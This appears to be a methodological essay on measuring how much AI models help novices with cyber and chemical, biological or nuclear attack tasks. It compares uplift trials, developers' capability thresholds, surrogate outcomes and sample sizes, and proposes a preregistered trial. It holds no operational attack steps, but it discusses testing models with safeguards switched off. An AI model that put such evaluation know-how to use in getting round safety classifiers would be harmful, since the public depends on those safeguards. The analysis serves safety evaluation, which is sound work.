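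In the briefing, elite teams completed each challenge 4.1 times as fast, and their solve-rate ratio was 1.69. SecurityBrief US describes the speed figure as a rise in output of as much as 4.1 times. But a team that works four times as fast can't solve four times as many challenges if it runs out of ones it can solve.

Even the solve rate can be calculated in several ways. Hack The Box reports that 87 AI teams and 441 human-only teams completed at least one challenge, which is 72.5% and 46% of those that tried, a ratio of about 1.6. (The briefing prints the AI figure as 73.3%.) The briefing also gives solve rates of 27% and 16%, a ratio of about 1.7, and its cover suggests that these cover only teams that completed at least one challenge. If so, including the teams that solved nothing would lower the rates to about 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7.

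The briefing's headline figure of 3.2 is the average of the ratios for each challenge, so a challenge that few people solve counts as much as one that many solve. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and another 5% of the time, while human-only teams solve them 20% and 1% of the time. The ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5, although AI teams solve only 2.1 times as many challenges in total. Hack The Box reasonably chose this method to stop popular challenges from dominating the result, but it lets a few successes on rarely solved challenges change the average a lot.

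The ranking is a bigger problem for judging whether AI helps novices or experts more. Hack The Box filtered teams by their position in the competition, which agents affected, so a team of beginners with a very good agent could finish near the top and count as elite. The briefing labels its figures for all teams together "early career", and I see no evidence in it that lower-ranked teams had less experience. If the company took the top 5% within each group, the elite comparison also includes only six AI teams, against about 48 human-only ones.

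A proper test would measure skill before the competition. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* does distinguish users by expertise. Users with little competition experience got stuck in "rabbit holes" on harder challenges, while those with high expertise in both competitions and AI scored higher because they could give the agent relevant knowledge. But a higher score with an agent doesn't imply a larger uplift from it. If novices improved from 5% to 30% and experts from 50% to 60%, the experts would still score twice as high, even though the novices gained 25 percentage points and the experts gained 10.

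### Published estimates side by side

Another set of trials shows that the rule for deciding what counts as uplift can matter as much as the measure. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had people with limited training write chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans, some with AI and some with public tools. Experts rated each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which group had written it. Some AI-assisted plans received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed "material uplift", meaning a statistically significant and sizeable improvement over public tools, only for radiological plans. A plan can reach an expert standard without showing uplift if people using public tools do nearly as well.

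Gupta and colleagues also separated two kinds of help. They estimated "generative" uplift by comparing people who wrote plans with the model to people who wrote them without it. For "revisionist" uplift, they had one group write plans without the model on the first day and revise them with it on the second. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the second-day improvement could have come from extra time and a fresh look at the plan. This makes the generative estimate better evidence of the model's effect.

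The next table lists the main published estimates by outcome measure. Participants used all of the AI systems as chatbots or much like chatbots. Unless noted otherwise, each estimate is the ratio of the AI arm's result to the control arm's.

| Trial | Participants | Outcome measure | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2023 models | Teams of researchers | Average plan score | 0.94 |
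| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Biologists and students | Average accuracy of written answers, out of 10 | +0.88 points for biologists, +0.25 for students |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Groups of eight to ten | Average score for an acquisition plan | 2.53 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Biologists with doctorates | Average score for a virology protocol | 1.97 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Novices | Share of protocols judged feasible | Almost 5 |
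| Gupta and colleagues | People with limited training | Several ratings of attack plans | Material uplift in one field of four |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | Novices | Accuracy on biology questions | 4.16 as an odds ratio (about 3.5 as a ratio of accuracies) |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices | Laboratory steps reached | AI arm ahead at 21 of 22 |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices | Success at a typical laboratory task (pooled model) | 1.42 |
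| Hong and colleagues | Novices | Completion of the core laboratory tasks | 0.79 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Novices | Completion of a laboratory task, first attempt | 3 (three of five against one of five) |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices | Completion of the easiest attack chain | +18 percentage points |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Technical participants | Completion of the easiest attack chain | +5 percentage points |

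The table can't show how much of any difference in uplift came from the AI, because the tasks, participants and measures all changed along with the models. Uplift was 0.94 with the models of 2023 and 2.53 with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, then 0.79 in the laboratory that summer, though the AI had not got worse. People using the 2023 models wrote plans for an attack, while those in the laboratory had to grow cells and produce a virus.

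Participants differ even among trials of novices. Hong and colleagues accepted people with up to two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in a related subject for their biological task, and excluded anyone who had completed a degree in such a subject. Gupta and colleagues note that differences in definitions, baselines, rubrics and decision rules make results hard to compare across studies. Safeguards also varied. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, while half of the AI users in Aguirre and colleagues' trial encountered refusals.

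*From Protocol to Pipette* compares two of these rows, the roughly fourfold gain on biology questions and the laboratory trial in which about 5% of each group finished, and concludes that AI is removing cognitive obstacles faster than physical ones. The five-stage model partly supports this conclusion. If AI had helped as much at the bench as it did with questions, the gains would have multiplied across several tasks and completion should have risen more than fourfold, but it did not rise. However, only nine people completed the core sequence, and some failures that looked physical came from choosing the wrong DNA pieces, so the contrast between thinking and handling is less clear than the two figures make it seem.

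The three laboratory rows from Hong and colleagues are easier to compare, because the same people used the same AI models. Their estimates range from an advantage at nearly every step to a slightly lower completion rate. The choice of measure and statistical model accounts for the whole range, so a difference of similar size between two trials needn't mean that one AI system is more dangerous than the other.

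RAND's cyber trial and the re-test by Sperisen and colleagues provide the best comparison over time because both used the same challenges. But the re-test also replaced novices using a chatbot with researchers overseeing an agent, so it is only indirect evidence of how much an agent would raise a novice's chance of finishing.

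## Which outcome should decide

Researchers should choose the primary outcome based on the decision it has to inform, because different decisions can require different measures. For example, a developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards wants to know how many more novices could succeed with it, while a security team deciding where to add a barrier wants to know which stage still stops them.

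### What developers' thresholds require

AI developers publish capability thresholds, which describe AI abilities that call for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. Anthropic's example of such a background is an undergraduate STEM degree, so a trial of people with no scientific training would test a less trained group than the threshold describes.

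This threshold concerns a working weapon and its use. Nobody could ethically run a trial that measured that outcome, so every feasible measure is a surrogate, including completion of a harmless laboratory task. Anthropic doesn't define how much help is significant, and it acknowledges that it can't yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will be used to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

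OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold for biology and chemistry, called High. According to a forum post that quotes the framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches High if, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats.

That baseline affects which control arm a trial needs. Suppose 5% of novices complete a task with the tools of 2021, 40% with last year's AI model and 45% with a new one. The new model raises the completion rate by 5 percentage points over last year's model, but by 40 points over OpenAI's baseline. A trial that uses an older model as its control, like METR's pilot, can't show whether the new model crosses the threshold unless someone has also compared the older model with no AI.

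Neither company specifies how many more novices must succeed, or whether to measure the increase as a ratio or in percentage points, so whether a result meets the threshold could depend on how the threshold is interpreted.

Changing the wording of a threshold can also change which trial researchers need. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Researchers can test for significant help by comparing a team that has AI with a similar team that doesn't, but to test for substitution they would have to compare the AI team with one that has a leading specialist. According to The Next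 Web, Anthropic now says its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

Some cyber thresholds can be tested without a trial of novices. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the Astra model had reached the company's Critical level, which OpenAI describes as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The natural test of that ability is to run the agent alone. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also counts "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" as a cyber risk, and researchers can't measure that without participants who would have failed without the model's help.

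Developers may also act without waiting for proof. Before OpenAI concluded that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, it announced that it could not rule them out. If developers act when they cannot rule out a capability, the upper end of the confidence interval matters more than statistical significance, because a small trial can find no effect without excluding a worrying one. Suppose a government would worry about a gain of 10 percentage points in novices' success rate, and 5% of novices finish a task with or without AI. A trial would need about 75 people per arm to have an 80% chance of excluding a 10-point gain, and about 300 per arm to have the same chance of excluding a 5-point gain.

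Developers already treat some models as above the threshold for helping novices. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced in July 2025 that the company would treat that agent as High in biology and chemistry, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same rating for both GPT-6.2 models. Another trial of novices would probably not change these ratings, but it could show whether the safeguards work. To test this, one arm should use the model with its safeguards on and another with them off.

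The definitions may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. If researchers publish the completion rate in every arm, others can apply a new definition to the old results, which they can't do if the researchers report only whether a model crossed the threshold.

### Surrogates and the Prentice criterion

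In medicine, a treatment can improve a surrogate outcome, such as the number of irregular heartbeats, while making the real outcome, such as survival, worse. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 8.3% of patients who took either of two such drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those who took a placebo.

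The statistician Ross Prentice proposed conditions for a valid surrogate in 1989. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the real outcome, and the surrogate must help to predict the real outcome. The most demanding condition, often called the Prentice criterion, is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the real outcome. In an uplift trial, this means

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

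where T is completion, S is the surrogate, such as a plan score, and Z is the arm. In words, among people with equally good plans, those with AI must be exactly as likely to finish as those without it.

The next table uses invented numbers to show whether plan scores meet this criterion. For simplicity, people without AI do equally well on the computer task and the laboratory task in this example.

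| Arm | Share with a good plan | Finish with a good plan | Finish with a poor plan | Finish overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| Chatbot | 60% | 50% | 5% | 32% |
| Agent, computer task | 60% | 90% | 80% | 86% |
| Agent, laboratory task | 90% | 15% | 5% | 14% |

The chatbot satisfies the criterion. Its users finish more often only because more of them have good plans, so the plan score captures its whole effect.

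On the computer task, the agent's users write no better plans than the chatbot's users. But the agent runs the commands and corrects its errors, so most people finish even with a poor plan. Predicting completion from the plan scores would give a rate of 32% for the agent's users, but 86% of them finish.

In the laboratory, the agent gives nearly everybody a good plan, yet completion rates don't change. This could be because the plan no longer indicates what its owner knows. Someone who writes a good plan unaided can probably spot some mistakes at the bench, while someone whose agent wrote it may not be able to.

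Stage scores can fail the same test. If researchers end a trial after the third of six stages to save time, progress to stage 3 captures the AI's whole effect only if people who get that far are equally likely to finish in both arms. In the DNA task run by Hong and colleagues, AI users who reached the milestone went on to succeed less often than controls who reached it, though too few people reached it to be sure the difference was real. An agent that completes the later stages by itself would instead make AI users more likely than controls to finish after reaching stage 3, so the shortened trial would underestimate its effect. The problem mostly disappears if researchers follow participants through every stage, because they can then report completion as well.

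Researchers can check the criterion only by measuring the surrogate and completion in the same trial. But a small trial could easily miss a violation, and the result might not hold for the next AI system. For example, a plan score that predicted completion well for people using chatbots may not predict it once the AI can act.

### Execution, bottlenecks or separate scores

Researchers who run laboratory trials have made the strongest case for measuring execution. Romero-Severson and colleagues reserve the term "real uplift" for practical ability, and Hong and colleagues point out that much of the earlier evidence came from planning and looking up information. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds also support measuring execution, since both refer to creating a threat, which takes more than a document.

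Critics can reply that a completed stand-in task is only as informative as the task is realistic. Several of the 16 practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 raised this concern. One working on a cyber study asked why anyone would care about the uplift if the environment didn't resemble real networks. Another noted that researchers have to restrict participants to particular routes to make a study possible, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. But these objections also apply to written plans, because researchers choose the scenario and raters can only guess how it would turn out.

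Time is a more serious obstacle. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organisation received access to the model on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. An eight-week laboratory trial can't fit into that schedule. A trial of a computer task might fit if researchers had already recruited participants and built the environment, since each person needs only a day or so and a program can check the result. Agents therefore make completion more practical to measure for cyber tasks, but laboratory trials remain slow.

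One reason to prioritize bottleneck stages is that in RAND's cyber trial, hardly anyone finished the harder attack chains, and AI helped novices mainly at the start. A security team needs to know whether AI removes the barrier at the stage that stops most people, so its best choice is to start participants there. Basing a release decision on this test alone is riskier, because the researchers may have picked the wrong stage.

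Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, argue for measuring information acquisition, experimental planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately. They also want separate results for different kinds of users. In their view, a lone actor mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, while an organised group can turn the same information into practical capacity by pooling skills and equipment. They warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work.

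Separate scores would show which kinds of help an AI system provides, but testing five outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. Researchers would also need to decide what a mixed result means. If AI improves planning and troubleshooting but not execution, a developer could cite whichever score suited it.

Some of these scores may no longer measure what the participant can do, because an agent can find the information, make the plan and troubleshoot its own errors before the novice reads anything. Execution and recovery would still be informative in a laboratory, where the person has to do the physical work, but even that may change. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which scripts written by an AI model directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA correctly. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* calls physical access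 to laboratories and materials a barrier but not an absolute one.

Researchers can combine these positions by recording several outcomes and naming one as primary. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed using several measures of performance, and others recommended scoring subtasks separately. Completion is the best primary outcome for deciding whether novices can do something dangerous, wherever a safe stand-in for the dangerous task exists. The other measures are more useful for explaining the result.

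### Plans for work that nobody may carry out

Some parts of an attack, such as choosing a target or releasing a weapon, have no safe stand-in. Gupta and colleagues call this an irreducible limit on research into such weapons. Nobody carried out the plans in their study, and they write that researchers must not allow execution outside a controlled sandbox. They treat the experts' estimates of success as projections and hope for better proxies.

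The threshold exceedance framework lets researchers turn plan ratings into a decision by defining who counts as a non-expert, which stages and weapons the plans must cover, and how large an improvement has to be. In the study, 527 participants or teams produced plans. Experts rated each stage separately, assuming every earlier stage had succeeded.

The researchers used a Wilcoxon rank-sum test to compare people who wrote plans with the model to people who wrote them without it. This test ranks all the plans by score and checks whether one group has more of the high ranks than chance would explain. For people who revised their own plans with the model, they used a signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and compares the ranks of the improvements with those of the declines. If four people's scores changed by +4, +3, −1 and +2, the improvements would have ranks of 4, 3 and 2, totaling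 9, and the decline would have a rank of 1.

Gupta and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for each test stricter as the number of tests grows. With 25 tests, for example, each would need a P value below 0.002 instead of 0.05. The average score also had to rise by at least 10% of the scale, and the framework requires a measure to pass in both comparisons. These conditions make a false alarm unlikely, but important help from the model could still fail to meet one of them.

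The 10% rule is particularly hard to meet when success is rare. If experts raised their estimate of a plan's chance of success from 1% to 9%, the ninefold increase would fall short of the required ten percentage points, while an increase from 50% to 60% would be large enough. For an attack that could kill many people, the ninefold increase may well be more worrying.

For each kind of weapon, the framework also compares the experts' estimates with the share of known plots that got as far as using a weapon. It uses the lower of two averages, one from technical experts and one from operational experts. AI-assisted radiological plans averaged 23%, well above the historical 7% (three of 42 plots). Chemical plans averaged 11%, far below the historical 55%. The radiological plans received higher estimates, but they were also compared with a much lower historical rate, which the chemical plans would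 have exceeded too. This part of the framework has no control group, so it measures how promising the plans looked, not how much the AI improved them.

Even so, after the plan ratings showed material uplift for radiological plans, the developer added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content moderation. When it repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is a good reason to measure plans when the alternative is measuring nothing, but the result doesn't show how much the changes reduced anyone's ability to carry out an attack.

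Plan ratings also depend heavily on the people who give them. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, outside reviewers agreed that the model probably did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but they were uneasy that this conclusion relied so much on the subjective judgments of a few experts. They urged Anthropic to recruit more experts and expand its human-run evaluations. They also wanted new automated tests, because lengthy expert evaluations may become impractical as models improve.

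Simulation is a middle ground between a written plan and real execution. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, using harmless organisms as stand-ins. Researchers could give novices the same simulator, with and without the agent, to see whether they can complete a sequence of actions instead of only describing it. But a simulator can include only the failures its designers thought of, and many failures at a real bench come from things nobody thought to write down.

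### A design registered in advance

A harmless cyber task on an isolated network would be a good way to test novices with agents, because completion is safe, quick and easy to check. Participants would have a science or engineering degree, or similar training, but no background in security. The researchers would give everyone the same training in using AI, then randomly assign each person to one of three arms: no AI, a chatbot or an agent. The chatbot and agent would use the same model, so the difference between those arms would show the effect of letting the AI act.

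The researchers would need a guarantee that the model won't change during the trial. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described a model that began to refuse more requests after an update, though its name stayed the same. Interviewees also suggested an amnesty at the end of a study, so that control participants can admit that they used AI. The main analysis would still include these people, and a second analysis would leave them out.

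The primary outcome would be completion within eight hours of active time, and the main comparison would be between the agent arm and the arm without AI. Kelly and colleagues recommend a P value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new causal claims. If 5% of controls and 30% of agent users finish, the trial would need about 70 people per arm for an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, or roughly 45 per arm at 0.05. With 70 people per arm, the trial would also have about a three-in-four chance of ruling out a 10-point gain if the agent had no effect. It would probably be too small to detect a moderate difference between the agent and the chatbot, so the researchers should label that comparison exploratory.

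The secondary outcome would be the furthest stage each participant completed and the share of each arm that passed every stage. The researchers would choose the stages after a pilot and inspect the state of the target to check whether participants had completed them. A separate group could start at the stage that proved hardest in the pilot, but the researchers would not count them in the primary outcome.

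Blinded plan ratings would be the third outcome. Writing a plan might itself help people, particularly controls who would otherwise have started without one, so the researchers would ask a random half of each arm to write one during the first hour. Comparing the two halves would show whether planning changed completion. Before the experts saw the plans, someone outside the rating team would remove any mention of AI, as facilitators did for Gupta and colleagues with phrases such as "the LLM told me". Kelly and colleagues warn that AI can raise scores through fluency or length alone, so the rubric should give no credit for either. The researchers could then roughly check the Prentice criterion by comparing completion among participants in different arms whose plans scored similarly.

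A shortcut would count as completion only if the same route would exist outside the trial. Two assessors would decide doubtful cases from the logs before anyone compared the arms. The researchers would also publish the results two ways, once counting every shortcut as a success and once counting every shortcut as a failure.

One interviewee suggested asking decision-makers before a study how well its task represents the real danger, and preregistering what people expect the results to imply. For this trial, the researchers would also ask decision-makers how large a gain in the completion rate would change a decision. If the answer was 10 percentage points, the researchers could register the following interpretations.

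| Completion with the agent, compared with no AI | Other results | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly higher | Plans also better | The agent enables more novices to finish, and a plan trial would have detected some benefit |
| Significantly higher | Plans no better | The agent enables more novices to finish, and a plan trial would have missed it |
| No significant increase; a 10-point gain excluded | Participants get further | The agent helps novices as far as a bottleneck, which the stage results should identify |
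| No significant increase; a 10-point gain excluded | Better plans but no further progress | The agent improves the documents without improving execution |
| No significant increase; a 10-point gain still possible | Any | The trial can't rule out an important effect |

If almost everyone in both arms finished the task, a ceiling effect would make it useless for measuring uplift, even if the interval excluded a 10-point gain. The researchers should therefore also register a maximum completion rate for controls, perhaps 30%, above which they would not treat a null result as reassuring.

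The team would run the agent alone on the same task sheet at least 70 times. These runs would not affect the primary result, since an attacker who relies entirely on an agent is still an attacker. But if the agent alone finished far more often than novices did, a low completion rate among novices should not reassure a developer much. One interviewee complained that studies often confuse how well people use AI today with how well they might use the same model after a few years of practice. The agent-alone rate roughly indicates how much novices could improve.

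For a laboratory task, researchers could keep the same order of outcomes, but the trial would take weeks instead of hours, and fewer participants would probably finish. Researchers could add expert ratings for the stages that participants aren't allowed to carry out. They should report those ratings separately instead of averaging them with completion, because high ratings for those stages could hide that nobody finished the permitted ones.
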